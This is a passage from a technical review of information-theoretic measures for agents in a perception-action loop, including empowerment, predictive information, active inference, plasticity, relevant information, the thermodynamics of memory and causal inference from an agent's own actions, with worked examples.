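where the last two are averages over the possible values of K and W. An agent can therefore gain empowerment by improving its memory, with no change in the world or its body. It needs to distinguish only those states in which its actions have different effects. In the example, that means the wiring and not the colour of the wall.

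Most calculations also assume that the agent chooses the whole sequence in advance. If it plans two presses of the lamp's buttons together, they still give 0 bits about the final reading, because the lamp ends up on half the time under every plan. But an agent that watches the lamp after the first press learns the wiring and can use the second press to leave the lamp on or off, which is 1 bit of control. Capdepuy used directed information to extend empowerment to such closed-loop agents, and gave an example in which feedback increases empowerment.

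Salge and colleagues do not regard empowerment as a form of curiosity, although learning can increase it. An agent that already has many options where it stands has no reason to explore the rest of the world. They see empowerment as a complement to objectives that reward exploration.

### Predictive information

Predictive information depends on the readings that an agent actually receives. It is the mutual information between the past and the future of its sensor values. The complete past and future are rarely manageable, so robot studies generally use a single step:

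I(Sₜ; Sₜ₊₁) = H(Sₜ₊₁) − H(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ)

In *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013) call the first term diversity and the second compliance. Suppose a robot stands in a room with four walls of different colours and sees one wall at a time.

| Behaviour | Diversity | Remaining uncertainty | Predictive information |
|---|---|---|---|
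| Stands still | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Faces a random wall at each step | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Turns steadily clockwise | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

For this reason, *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors* (2013) predicts that a robot that maximises predictive information will behave in varied ways without becoming chaotic or random. The example also shows a limit of the one-step version. A sensor with four values can provide at most two bits, so the robot could turn clockwise forever, since no other behaviour would increase its predictive information.

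Two kinds of path connect successive sensor readings in the graph. One runs through the world alone, Sₜ ← Wₜ → Wₜ₊₁ → Sₜ₊₁, and the other runs through the agent's memory and action. Predictive information includes both, so a camera watching a traffic light collects predictive information without doing anything, although its empowerment is 0. The review *The use of information theory in evolutionary biology* (2011) uses "predictive information" differently, for the mutual information between an action and the next sensor value. A traffic light that the agent doesn't affect would contribute nothing to that quantity.

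Ay, Zahedi and others tried the one-step measure as a learning rule in studies published in 2008 and 2010. The robots they used were physically connected but otherwise acted independently. According to Zahedi and colleagues' summary, the robots developed coordinated behaviour even though coordination was not part of the objective. This is plausibly because a robot pulling against its neighbours gets sensor readings it cannot predict, so each robot gains by moving with the rest. In a 2006 study, Prokopenko and others evolved the movements of a snake-like robot. Its gait was more robust when the selection criterion included predictive information than when only the distance travelled counted. *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) used the same drive to generate a robot's behaviour in experiments with people.

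### Adding predictive information to a reward

According to the 2011 review, it is unclear whether such measures can serve as objectives. Predictive information should rise as a robot learns to behave appropriately, but maximising it may not produce appropriate behaviour. Zahedi and colleagues tested a related question in three simulated tasks by adding predictive information to the ordinary task reward, with its weight expressed as a percentage of the largest possible reward. The learning algorithm repeatedly made small random changes to a neural network's parameters and moved towards those that scored better. For comparison, they also ran the tasks with only the diversity term, the entropy of the sensor values, as the added reward.

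In the first task, a cart had to swing up a pole and balance it. The reward was zero unless the pole was within 5 degrees of upright. Balancing the pole conflicts with maximizing predictive information, since the angle of a balanced pole hardly varies. With the controller that learned best, adding predictive information sped up learning for roughly the first 4,000 of 10,000 updates. After about 5,000 updates, the runs without it had largely caught up, and only the smallest weight, 1.25%, still gave an advantage. None of the differences was statistically significant. Adding entropy alone improved the speed of learning and the final performance at every weight.

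The second task was walking with a six-legged robot on flat ground. The reward was the distance covered, so every small improvement in the gait immediately increased the reward. Neither measure had any noticeable effect.

In the third task, a six-legged robot had to climb out of a walled arena and got no reward until it was outside. Its network had 156 adjustable parameters and no built-in knowledge of walking. The table gives the average number of updates needed to learn to escape.

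| Height of the walls | Task reward only | With predictive information at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| No wall | 500 | 250 |
| 0.1 m | 1,100 | 350 |
| 0.2 m | 5,000 | 1,000 |

The added drive helped most where the task was hardest, but in the long run the robots that had it performed no better than the others, and sometimes worse. Entropy alone again did as well as predictive information. According to Zahedi and colleagues, the drive helped early on because the reward was rare, and seeking varied readings kept a robot exploring until it first succeeded. The results therefore support the idea that diversity aids exploration, but give little evidence that predictability adds anything.

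Zahedi and colleagues advise against using a fixed sum of the two rewards as a general method. They had kept the weight constant because they thought of the drive as a lasting motivation, but now suggest reducing the weight as the agent learns. Their experiments leave open whether predictive information works better on its own, as in the earlier studies of coordination, which had no task for it to interfere with.

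### The agent's model beside the true loop

Empowerment requires an agent to predict the effects of actions it has not taken, and so do most other intrinsic motivations if the agent uses them for planning. The agent makes these predictions with an internal model, which may be wrong. Biehl and colleagues separate this model from the true loop in their reconstruction of active inference, which is based on a version that Friston and colleagues published in 2015. They draw the model as a second Bayesian network beside the network of the true loop.

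| Part | True loop | Agent's model |
|---|---|---|
| World | Fixed mechanism α | Estimated states, which need not match the real ones, and a table with unknown parameters |
| Sensor | Fixed mechanism β | The same sensor values, and a table with unknown parameters |
| Memory | Stores all past readings and actions | Absent |
| Action | Depends on memory through π | Has no causes |

The last row means that the agent does not model its own decisions. It treats its past actions as known facts and tries out future actions by setting their values in the model, which amounts to an intervention.

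The agent uses its memory to calculate a probability distribution over the hidden states and θ, which stands for all the unknown parameters. This distribution extends the belief state, which assumes that the agent knows the tables. The agent combines the distribution with its model to predict future states and readings for each possible sequence of future actions. If the model treats the complete history of readings and actions as the state of the world, the agent updates its beliefs and predicts in the same way as the Bayesian agent of universal reinforcement learning, a theory of agents in unknown environments.

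Exact calculation soon becomes impossible, because the agent has to sum over all sequences of past states. With only two world states, there are already more than a million sequences after 20 steps. Variational inference replaces the exact distribution by a simpler one, r, which treats the hidden variables as independent of one another. The agent adjusts r to minimise the variational free energy

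F = −log₂ q(readings | actions) + D(r ‖ q(hidden states, θ | readings, actions))

where q denotes probabilities in the agent's model and D is the relative entropy. The first term measures how surprising the readings are and does not depend on r. Minimising F therefore brings r as close as possible to the exact distribution. The method tends to make an agent overconfident, since r often neglects unlikely possibilities.

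### Expected free energy

F concerns readings that the agent already has, so it cannot rate future actions by itself. For that purpose, active inference uses the expected free energy. For a single future step it is

G(a) = H(S | W, a) + D( q(S | a) ‖ P*(S) )

where S and W are the future reading and world state predicted by the model, and P* is a distribution of desired readings that the designer supplies. The agent prefers actions with low G. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain about the reading if the state were known, so it penalises noisy observations. The second penalises readings that differ from the desired ones. For a longer plan, the agent adds up the values of G for the individual steps.

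Writing out the relative entropy gives an equivalent form:

G(a) = −I(W; S | a) − ∑ q(s | a) log₂ P*(s)

An agent that minimises G therefore seeks readings that tell it about the world as well as readings that it prefers.

The tiger problem can serve as an example if we change it so that the agent sees what is behind the door it opens. The four possible readings are then a growl on the left, a growl on the right, the treasure and the tiger. Let log₂ P* of each reading equal its payoff divided by 10, plus a constant that is the same for every action. Before the agent hears any growl, listening provides 0.39 bits and its payoff of −1 counts as −0.10, for a total of 0.29. Opening a door provides 1 bit, but its expected payoff of −45 counts as −4.50, for a total of −3.50.

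| Growls so far, all from one side | Value of listening | Value of opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | −3.50 |
| One | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Two | −0.05 | 0.86 |

These values are −G without the constant, so higher is better. The agent listens until it has heard two growls from the same side, then opens the other door. This matches the optimal rule, even though the agent looks only one step ahead.

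The agreement depends on the strength of the preferences. If we divide the payoffs by 100 instead of 10, listening at the start is worth 0.38 and opening a door 0.55. The agent then opens a door immediately, despite an even chance of meeting the tiger, because that is the quickest way to find out where the tiger was. Whoever chooses P* decides how many bits of information a given payoff is worth, since the formula does not determine this.

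### Can another objective take its place?

Biehl and colleagues observe that most approaches to acting under uncertainty have three separate parts: updating the agent's knowledge, rating the possible actions with an objective function, and selecting an action. Active inference combines all three in one calculation, and its literature gives the impression that expected free energy is the only objective function that fits.

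To test this, Biehl and colleagues rewrite other objectives as functions of the same predictions. Every quantity in the table refers to the agent's model, and a is the sequence of actions under consideration.

| Objective | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| Expected free energy, with the sign reversed | −H(S \| W, a) − D( q(S \| a) ‖ P*(S) ) |
| Empowerment | Capacity from the actions that follow a to the final reading |
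| Predictive information | I(earlier future readings; later future readings \| a) |
| Knowledge seeking | I(future readings; θ \| a) |

A knowledge-seeking agent chooses the actions from which it expects to learn the most about the parameters θ, which describe how the world and its sensors work. A screen of random dots might hold its attention until it learned that the dots were random, whereas an agent that maximised the entropy of its readings would keep watching. Friston and colleagues added the knowledge-seeking term to a 2017 version of expected free energy, so these objectives are less distinct than their names suggest.

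The selection step can be the same for all of them. Active inference gives each action sequence a probability proportional to e^(κQ), where Q is its value under the chosen objective and κ sets how strongly the agent favours the best sequence. The agent then minimises a sum of two terms,

F(φ) + D( r(a) ‖ the probabilities proportional to e^(κQ) ),

where φ stands for its beliefs about the world and r(a) for its distribution over actions. Q depends on φ, so the beliefs appear in both terms, and this is how active inference combines updating and choice in a single minimisation. Nothing in the sum requires Q to be the negative of expected free energy. Biehl and colleagues conclude that, in principle, any of the other objectives can replace it.

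In this simplified version, the combined calculation may also offer less of an advantage than it seems to. If r(a) can take any form, the agent can make the second term zero whatever its beliefs are, so the minimum is the same as if it had first updated its beliefs and then chosen its actions. In the full version, the agent also infers κ and the second term need not be zero, so the choice of action can influence the beliefs.

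Biehl and colleagues set out reasons for supporters of active inference to keep expected free energy as their objective. According to the free energy principle, the theory's basis, living things are self-organising systems that must act to minimise variational free energy, or their states would disperse. Friston and colleagues describe expected free energy as having the same form as variational free energy, or even as following from it. If that is right, the objective follows from what keeps an organism in existence, while empowerment or predictive information would need a separate justification. Supporters can also point to simulations in which active inference reproduces a range of neural phenomena in the human brain. The theory's claim to biological plausibility therefore depends on all its parts together, and may not hold if some are replaced.

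The derivation is the weaker part of this case. Biehl and colleagues could neither find nor construct a model for which ordinary variational inference yields active inference as published in 2015. They add that the sum above is not strictly a variational free energy, because φ appears in both the approximation and the distribution being approximated. The argument from biology is harder to settle. Biehl and colleagues show that the equations also work with other objectives, but they ran no simulations to compare the resulting behaviour, and they leave the question of which objective best describes living organisms to experiments.

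### Plasticity, the influence of observations on the agent

Empowerment measures how much an agent can influence what it observes. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) introduces plasticity, a measure of how much observations can influence the agent. The name comes from the capacity of brains and neural networks to change with experience.

Their agents and environments have no specified internal structure. An agent is any function from the history so far to probabilities for the next action, and an environment is any function from the history to probabilities for the next reading. Exchanging actions and readings turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. For empowerment they start from Capdepuy's definition,

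max I(Aⁿ → Sⁿ), over the agents under consideration,

where the arrow denotes directed information, summed over n steps. Plasticity uses the flow from readings to actions. An agent's plasticity is therefore the empowerment of its environment, and the reverse is also true.

Ordinary directed information always starts at the first step and compares sequences of equal length. Abel and colleagues generalise it to measure, for instance, how much the readings of steps 11 to 20 influenced the actions of steps 15 to 30. For each action in the second period, they measure how much the readings in the first period reduce uncertainty about it, given all earlier actions and all readings before step 11. Conditioning on the past removes confounders, such as an instruction at step 1 that determines both a later reading and a later action. The new measure is zero if the readings come after the actions, and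 its values over shorter periods add up to its value over the whole period. It can therefore be used to track plasticity while an agent learns, which matters because artificial neural networks often lose plasticity during training.

The flows in the two directions still add up to the mutual information between actions and readings. Suppose an agent has two actions and interacts with its environment for 100 steps. Its actions contain at most 100 bits, so the two flows cannot total more than that. For the robot that repeats the readings of its broken sensor, all the information flows from readings to actions. If a robot tosses a coin to choose each action and its world echoes the action back, 100 bits flow from actions to readings and none flow back. Abel and colleagues prove that empowerment and plasticity can be in tension, so a designer may have to give up some of one to get more of the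 other.

In a single environment without chance, directed information would not detect the influence of readings on a deterministic agent, just as transfer entropy does not detect the influence of the copying cells. Taking the largest value of directed information over many environments would detect it, much as empowerment takes the largest value over many agents.

Abel and colleagues also speculate that a system is an agent exactly when its plasticity and its empowerment are both above zero. A weather station would fail this test because it doesn't affect anything it measures, and a sprinkler on a timer would fail because it doesn't respond to anything. An automatic door would pass because it reacts to visitors and lets them through, which changes what its sensor detects next.

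## How much an agent must sense and remember

More information is better under both empowerment and predictive information, but sensing and remembering use energy. Van Dijk (2013), in *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour*, cites estimates that a resting fly uses 10% of its energy on its eye and a human about 20% on the brain. He therefore expects evolution to remove sensory and cognitive capacity that an animal does not need, as it did in blind cavefish. If he is right, it is useful to know how few bits an agent needs to act well.

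Some evidence seems to count against this. Toads have light receptors that respond to a single photon, which might suggest that evolution pushes the senses as far as physics allows. Van Dijk answers that such senses develop where their benefits outweigh their drawbacks, and that other animals have lost senses; some moths, for example, no longer hear. A second objection is that Barlow withdrew his prediction that the brain would strip redundancy from its signals, partly because the higher levels of the brain have many more neurons than the lower ones. But van Dijk is concerned with discarding unimportant information, not with storing the rest compactly, and discarding information saves even more if the brain stores everything many times over.

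### The fewest bits for a given reward

In papers of 2001 and 2006, Polani and others defined the relevant information of a task, which Tishby and Polani, in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, describe as the least information processing that can achieve a given reward. For a required value v, it is

min I(W; A), over all policies π(a | w) with an expected value of at least v.

Suppose a robot in a 3 × 3 grid has to reach the north-east corner and is equally likely to be in any of the other eight cells. Specifying its cell takes 3 bits. In the two cells along the northern wall it must go east, and in the two along the eastern wall it must go north. In the other four, either move is on a shortest route.

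| Rule | I(W; A) in bits | Average number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| Go north until the wall, then east | 0.81 | 2.25 |
| Toss a coin where both moves help | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| The same, but choose the useless move one time in ten at a wall | 0.27 | 2.41 |
| Toss a coin everywhere | 0 | 3.69 |

The first rule is deterministic, so I(W; A) equals the entropy of the action. The robot goes north in six cells and east in two, which gives H(0.25) ≈ 0.81 bits. Under the second rule both moves are equally common, so the action has an entropy of 1 bit. The rule chooses by coin toss in half of the cells, which leaves an average of 0.5 bits of entropy when the cell is known, so I(W; A) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits. No other shortest-route rule uses less information, so the relevant information for an average of 2.25 moves is 0.5 bits. The third rule halves the information again and makes the journey only about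 7% longer.

In a reactive agent, all information about the world reaches the action through the sensor value and cannot increase on the way, so I(W; A) ≤ I(W; S). The sensor must therefore carry at least 0.5 bits about the cell to support shortest routes, but even a sensor that carries more may be useless. If the cells were coloured like a chessboard, a colour sensor would provide 1 bit about the robot's position but would not help it choose between north and east.

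Tishby and Polani distinguish relevant information from the older "value of information", which Howard introduced in 1966 to measure the extra reward an agent can earn by knowing something. For a memoryless robot in this grid, knowing its cell saves 1.44 moves, which is the value of that information. The relevant information is the 0.5 bits the robot needs to save those moves.

### Adding information costs to the value recursion

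Relevant information covers one decision at a time. Tishby and Polani extend the cost to the whole future, for an agent that can in principle see the state of the world. They define the "information-to-go" from state w and action a, written J here, as

J(w, a) = E log₂ [ P(w₁, a₁, w₂, a₂, … | w, a) / ( P̂(w₁) π̂(a₁) P̂(w₂) π̂(a₂) … ) ]

where E is the average over all possible futures. The numerator is the probability of a future under the agent's policy. The denominator is the probability it would have if every state and action were an independent draw. P̂ gives all states the same probability, and π̂(a) is the average of π(a | w) over the states. J therefore measures how many bits it takes to specify the future, compared with a guess that ignores all connections between steps.

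A recursion follows because the next state depends only on the current state and action. The numerator splits into

P(w₁ | w, a) × π(a₁ | w₁) × P(w₂, a₂, … | w₁, a₁).

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the last factor, together with the rest of the denominator, gives the information-to-go from the next step. Writing w′ and a′ for the next state and action, we get

J(w, a) = ∑ P(w′ | w, a) π(a′ | w′) [ log₂ P(w′ | w, a)/P̂(w′) + log₂ π(a′ | w′)/π̂(a′) + J(w′, a′) ]

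summed over w′ and a′. The usual recursion for the expected reward has the same form:

Q(w, a) = ∑ P(w′ | w, a) π(a′ | w′) [ R + Q(w′, a′) ]

The two logarithms take the place of the reward R. The first measures the environment's response to the action, and the second measures the agent's decision. The second term, averaged over equally likely states, is I(W; A), the quantity minimised in the definition of relevant information.

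To trade the two off, Tishby and Polani minimise

F(w, a) = J(w, a) − β Q(w, a).

The parameter β is an exchange rate, the number of bits that the agent will spend to gain one unit of reward. The best policy for a given β satisfies

π(a | w) = π̂(a) 2^(−F(w, a)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two actions are equally common overall and have the same information-to-go, but one makes the journey a move longer. With β = 1, the agent chooses the better action twice as often as the other, and with β = 5 it does so 32 times as often. The policy, F and π̂ depend on one another, so the algorithm recalculates each in turn until they stop changing. This combines value iteration with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. In Tishby and Polani's calculations, it settled on a single policy for every finite β, though they do not prove that it must.

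In a test of the method on a simple maze, an agent starts in the lower left corner, has to reach the upper right, and loses 1 at every step until it arrives. With a small β, the agent moved almost at random, using little information but taking a long route to the goal. As β increased, its choices became more definite and its route shorter. For very large β, the method finds a shortest route and, among all policies that do so, selects one with the least information-to-go, whereas ordinary value iteration does not distinguish between shortest routes.

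J includes the environment's processing as well as the agent's. If every move succeeds in a maze with N cells, the environment's term is log₂ N bits at each step whatever the agent does, so over a fixed number of steps J varies only with the agent's decisions. If outcomes depend on chance, a policy can lower J by leading the agent to places where its actions have more varied outcomes, which does not make its decisions any easier. Tishby and Polani leave for later work a version that counts only the agent's processing.

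The method also shows when predictive information would be a good substitute for reward. Tishby and Polani find that the environment that minimises F has transition probabilities proportional to 2^(βR), so a transition becomes exponentially more likely the more reward it brings. In such a "perfectly adapted" environment, all information about the future is worth having, and maximising predictive information amounts to maximising reward. In other environments, much of what an agent could predict is irrelevant to its reward. They suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that evolution may bring organisms and their surroundings closer to this match.

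### What a fully observed state leaves out

Tishby and Polani treat the world state and the sensor value as one variable and give the agent no memory. They argue that this still allows for partial observability, because an agent with a limited number of bits cannot use everything it could see. But the minimisation selects which bits the agent uses, so its result is the best that any sensor of that capacity could support, whereas a real sensor supplies particular bits, such as the colours of the chessboard.

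In the tiger problem, a single growl carries 0.39 bits about where the tiger is. When an agent opens a door after two growls from the same side, its choice of door carries 1 − H(0.03) ≈ 0.80 bits. A reactive agent with the same hearing cannot match this, because it uses only the latest growl, so I(W; A) cannot exceed 0.39 bits. For an agent with memory, the limit is the information in all the growls together.

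An agent with a poor sensor and some memory can decide as well as one with a better sensor by taking longer, provided that the world does not change too quickly. A constraint on single decisions therefore doesn't determine how good a sensor must be. Tishby and Polani expect their approach to extend to agents with memory, but one would have to account separately for the bits the agent takes in and the bits it carries forward.

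### A starting point in a few memory states

A belief state keeps everything useful from the past, but it may require many numbers. To find out what is worth keeping in less space, one can fix the size of the memory and search for a controller that fills it with as much information as possible. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv did this in 2004 in *Organization of the Information Flow in the Perception-Action Loop of Evolved Agents*, using an agent on an unlimited grid. A source in the centre emits a signal that weakens with the square of the distance. The agent's sensor points to whichever of the four neighbouring cells has the strongest signal, with ties broken at random. At each step the agent moves to a neighbouring cell.

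The agent starts in a random cell of a 5 × 5 square around the source and makes five moves. The aim is to maximise I(W₀; M₅), the information that the agent's final memory state carries about its starting cell. Because the starting cell is chosen independently at random, this is also the information flow from the start to the memory in Ay and Polani's sense. Specifying one of 25 cells takes 4.64 bits. If we measure distance in a straight line, the first reading provides only 1.6 bits, so the agent has to combine readings from several steps.

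Klyubin and colleagues evolved the controllers. Each controller was a table that gave the next action and memory state for every combination of sensor reading and current memory state. In each of 1,000 generations, the five best tables survived and each produced five altered copies. Agents in one population always had to follow the sensor towards the source, while those in the other could move freely.

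The free agents clearly captured more information than the gradient followers. A free agent can use its memory to choose moves that lead to more informative readings, while an agent that follows its sensor has no influence on what it reads next. Klyubin and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on the information that gradient followers could capture with each memory size. The limit assumes that the agent can keep all its readings and compress them once at the end, although the controllers had to compress at every step. The results suggested that free agents may not be able to exceed this limit either.

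To see what the memory encoded, they repeated the search with an 11 × 11 square and 15 moves, and mapped the starting cells that led to each final memory state. The states divided the square into regions with almost no overlap. Some controllers stored separate features of the starting position. For example, a gradient follower with eight memory states stored whether the agent had started in the northern or the southern half, and which colour its starting cell would have if the square were coloured like a chessboard. The agent can easily keep track of the colour because every move takes it to a cell of the other colour.

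Nobody had specified these features, but the choice of objective still matters. The controllers maximised the number of bits about the start, regardless of how useful those bits were. An agent that had to find its way home would need the direction and distance, and would have little use for the chessboard colour. In the later study *Representations of Space and Time in the Maximization of Information Flow*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2007) again evolved finite-state controllers to maximise information flow through the loop, and analysed how the controllers implicitly represented time as well as space.

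### What memory saves and what it costs

An agent with memory may need fewer bits from its sensor. Suppose a robot repeatedly walks ten steps north and then ten steps east from the same starting point. Without memory, the robot needs 1 bit about its position for each action, because north and east are equally common. If it remembers its last action, it will usually repeat it. Within each walk, it then needs the sensor only to detect when to turn, which averages about 0.25 bits per step after the first, and its memory supplies the other 0.75 bits.

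Van Dijk studied this kind of trade-off in agents that remember an action and in agents that choose their actions in several stages. Both arrangements reduced the bandwidth some part of the agent needed, but increased it in another part, at another time, or for the whole agent. When he combined them, each part could work with a smaller bandwidth without raising the total or lowering performance, which he calls a "free lunch".

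He then extended relevant information to include the later informational effects of an action, much as Tishby and Polani do. Agents that minimised this extended quantity tended to avoid uncertain situations and simplify their surroundings. For example, an agent that clears an obstacle from its path makes an effort now but has less to watch out for later. The agents with memory also developed a memory that helped them predict.

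A different way to price memory is to charge for everything that connects the past with the future. Ortega and Tishby (2016), in *Memory shapes time perception and intertemporal choices*, describe an agent as maximising, on average,

expected future reward − (1/β) I(past; future)

where past and future include both actions and readings. A larger β makes memory cheaper. The information term is the predictive information of the whole interaction, which a robot driven by curiosity might try to increase. Here the agent pays for it, and so should keep only as much as its reward justifies.

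Ortega and Tishby's simulated agents play two slot machines with different chances of paying out. An agent that already knows the odds needs no memory, because no outcome changes its predictions or its choice. An agent that has to learn the odds must remember how often each machine has paid out, but not the order, just as the tiger agent needs only its count.

The formula does not show where the memory is. Ortega and Tishby point out that a cleaning robot with only a few internal states could store more information in the objects around it, so the formula counts the memory of the agent and environment together. A designer who wants to know how much memory to build into the robot would have to separate the two.

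### The energy an agent can extract

So far, the price of a bit has been a parameter that someone chooses. Thermodynamics supplies a lower limit on the price, and sometimes a gain. Fiderer and colleagues assume that the agent works at constant temperature and that all its symbols have the same internal energy. The most work it can then extract on average from one step is

H(output) − H(input)

in units of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Turning a bit with a known value into a random one can yield one unit of work, and resetting a random bit to 0 costs at least one unit.

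For an agent that goes from M and S to M′ and A′, this limit is H(M′, A′) − H(M, S). Each of these entropies is the entropy of the memory plus what remains uncertain once the memory is known. Over a long run the memory's own entropy cancels, because what it gains in one step is the starting point for the next. The average work per step is then at most the long-run average of

H(A | M) − H(S | M).

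An agent gains energy by receiving readings it can predict and producing actions that its memory does not determine. Fiderer and colleagues define the work capacity of an environment as the highest rate at which any agent can gain energy in it.

Most earlier work studied devices that read a tape, where the symbols written do not affect the symbols still to come. The agent's readings then do not depend on its actions, so the two terms can be optimised separately. Fiderer and colleagues prove that, for every memory size, the most efficient agents are exactly those that choose their actions completely at random, forget them, and use their memory to predict the tape as well as they can.

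In a closed loop the two aims can conflict, because predicting the next reading may require remembering the last action. The simplest case is an environment that returns each action unchanged as the next reading. The agent then has as much information about the next reading as it remembers about the action, so the two terms are equal and no agent can gain anything.

In a second environment, action 0 always produces the reading 0, and action 1 produces 0 or 1 with equal probability.

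| Agent | H(A \| M) | H(S \| M) | Work per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses by a fair coin and forgets | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Chooses 0 with probability 0.71 and forgets | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Chooses 0 with probability 0.71 and remembers | 0 | 0.29 | −0.29 |

The second agent achieves the work capacity. The third predicts its readings better but has to supply energy instead of gaining it, because remembering the action reduces the first term by more than the second. An agent that always chose 0 would predict perfectly but gain no energy. Fiderer and colleagues prove that in this environment, for every memory size, the most efficient agents differ both from those that predict best and from those whose actions are most random. A copy of its own motor command helped the robot in the corridor work out where it was, but in this environment keeping the same kind of record takes energy.

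An efficient agent may still need memory. In another example, a reading of 1 is always followed by a 0. After a 0, the next reading is 0 with probability (1 + r)/2 if the agent chose action 0, and (1 − r)/2 if it chose action 1. When r = 0, the actions have no influence and the environment is equivalent to a tape. An agent that remembers whether the last reading was a 1 can then extract 1/3 of a unit per step, compared with 0.08 for an agent without memory.

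Fiderer and colleagues searched numerically for the best agents at values of r between 0 and 1. Agents with two memory states extracted more work than any fully predictive agent, and adding a third or fourth state brought no improvement. The two-state agents predicted their readings better than an agent without memory, but gave up some predictive accuracy by forgetting some of their past actions. At r = 1 the agent's actions fully determine what follows, and predictive agents were again among the best.

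These figures are limits for ideal devices, and real ones would extract less. The agents' only task is to gain energy, so the results do not show that forgetting helps an agent looking for food or avoiding a tiger. Fiderer and colleagues suggest that one could give such an agent a task by making the readings that serve as rewards predictable, so that it would gain energy by bringing them about.

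## What an agent can infer from its own actions

To plan or to calculate its empowerment, an agent has to know what its actions would do. If nobody supplies this knowledge, the agent must get it from a record of what it remembered, did and sensed next. The record can mislead because the agent's reasons for acting when it did may be connected with what happened afterwards.

### Correcting for one's own reasons

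Suppose an agent in the tiger problem listens once and remembers which side the growl came from. It then opens the door away from the growl with probability 0.9 and the other door with probability 0.1, and sees what is behind the door it opened. The table shows what to expect from 1,000 openings of the right-hand door.

| What the agent remembers | Openings of the right-hand door | Treasure found | Success rate |
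|---|---|---|---|
| Growl on the left | 900 | 765 | 0.85 |
| Growl on the right | 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| Either | 1,000 | 780 | 0.78 |

When the agent chooses to open the right-hand door (action a), it finds the treasure 78% of the time, so P(treasure | a) = 0.78. But if someone made the agent open that door regardless of what it had heard, it would find the treasure only half the time, so P(treasure | do(a)) = 0.5. The tiger's position is a confounder because it affects the agent's choice, through the growl, and also determines what is behind the door.

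Ay and Zahedi prove that the agent can work out the second number from its own record, without an experiment:

P(s′ | do(a)) = ∑ P(s′ | m, a) P(m), summed over all memory states m

Growls from the left and the right are equally common, so the formula gives 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.5. The figure of 0.78 comes from weighting the same two success rates by 0.9 and 0.1, because most openings of the right-hand door follow a growl on the left.

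The proof uses the unrolled graph of the loop. Let H stand for everything that came before the memory state M, including the present state of the world. H affects M, M affects the action A, and H and A together affect the next reading S′. The intervention do(a) deletes the table for the action, which leaves

P(s′ | do(a)) = ∑ P(h) P(m | h) P(s′ | h, a) = ∑ P(m) P(h | m) P(s′ | h, a)

summed over h and m. The action depends on the past only through memory, so once M is known, the action says nothing more about H, and P(h | m) = P(h | m, a). Memory affects the next reading only through the action, so P(s′ | h, a) = P(s′ | h, m, a). With these two substitutions, the sum over h is P(s′ | m, a), which gives the formula. In terms of paths, the misleading connection runs from the action back through M to H and forward to S′, and conditioning on M blocks it.

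The same steps show that P(s′ | do(a), m) = P(s′ | m, a). An agent that knows its own memory state when choosing an action therefore needs no correction. If it remembers a growl on the left and its past success rate in that situation is 0.85, it should expect the same rate now. Ay and Zahedi call P(s′ | m, a) the agent's world model. It does not depend on how often the agent currently chooses each action in each memory state, but earlier choices can affect it because they help determine which world states occur with a given memory.

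Ay and Zahedi also derive the effect of setting the memory itself, which is what their virtual intervention requires:

P(s′ | do(m)) = ∑ P(a | m) ∑ P(s′ | m′, a) P(m′)

where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over memory states m′. An agent that remembers a growl on the left normally finds the treasure with probability 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78. For a memory planted at random, the formula gives 0.5, so the agent can calculate this loss without anyone disturbing it.

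### What the record must contain

The formula for do(a) requires a success rate for every action in every memory state. An agent that always opened the door away from the growl would have no record of opening the other one. It would know that it had found the treasure 85% of the time with each door. That record fits the tiger problem, but it also fits a world in which each door hides a treasure 85% of the time whatever the agent hears. The missing success rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so P(treasure | do(a)) could be anything from 0.425 to 0.925.

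The best policy for the original tiger problem has the same defect, since it always does the same thing at a given count. An agent that has not yet learned what its actions do must either sometimes act against its own judgement, and lose some reward, or know something about the problem in advance. For example, if it knew there was exactly one tiger and one treasure, it could infer the missing 0.15 from its success with the other door.

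The record must also include the agent's memory, because an outside observer who sees only actions and results will get 0.78 and cannot correct it. Like the belief update, the formula fails if someone who can see the tiger sometimes chooses the action.

An agent that has forgotten an observation can infer something about it from its own action. Suppose the agent has chosen a door but no longer remembers the growl. It should assign probability 0.78 to the treasure being behind that door, because its choice is evidence of what it heard. An agent that still remembers the growl learns nothing from its choice, since it already knows everything the choice was based on.

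### Imitating someone who knew more

Many artificial agents learn from records of what people did. These records usually leave out part of what the people knew, so they lack the memory that the formula requires. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the correct box. A model then learns from many records of which box the expert opened and what was in it, but the records leave out what the expert was told.

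The model predicts the expert as well as possible. It assigns probability one half to each box and, once the expert has chosen, probability one to a prize. But suppose the model has to act, and it picks box 1 by sampling from its own prediction. If it updates as though the expert had made this choice, it assigns probability one to the prize being in box 1, and so to winning. It would have done the same for box 2 if it had picked that box instead. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

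Write θ for the location of the prize, which is a part of the world state that stays fixed. When the model sets the action itself, the expert's table P(a | θ) has to go, and the choice leaves the model's belief about θ where it was:

P(prize | do(a)) = ∑ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

This is Ay and Zahedi's formula with the expert's knowledge in place of the agent's memory. The expert never opens the wrong box, so the records contain no frogs. Even a complete record of what the expert was told would not supply the 0 in the second term. Ortega and colleagues assume here that the model already includes how the boxes work.

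Once the model has seen a reading s, the two ways of updating its belief are

Conditioning: P(θ | a, s) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(s | θ, a)

Intervening: P(θ | do(a), s) ∝ P(θ) P(s | θ, a)

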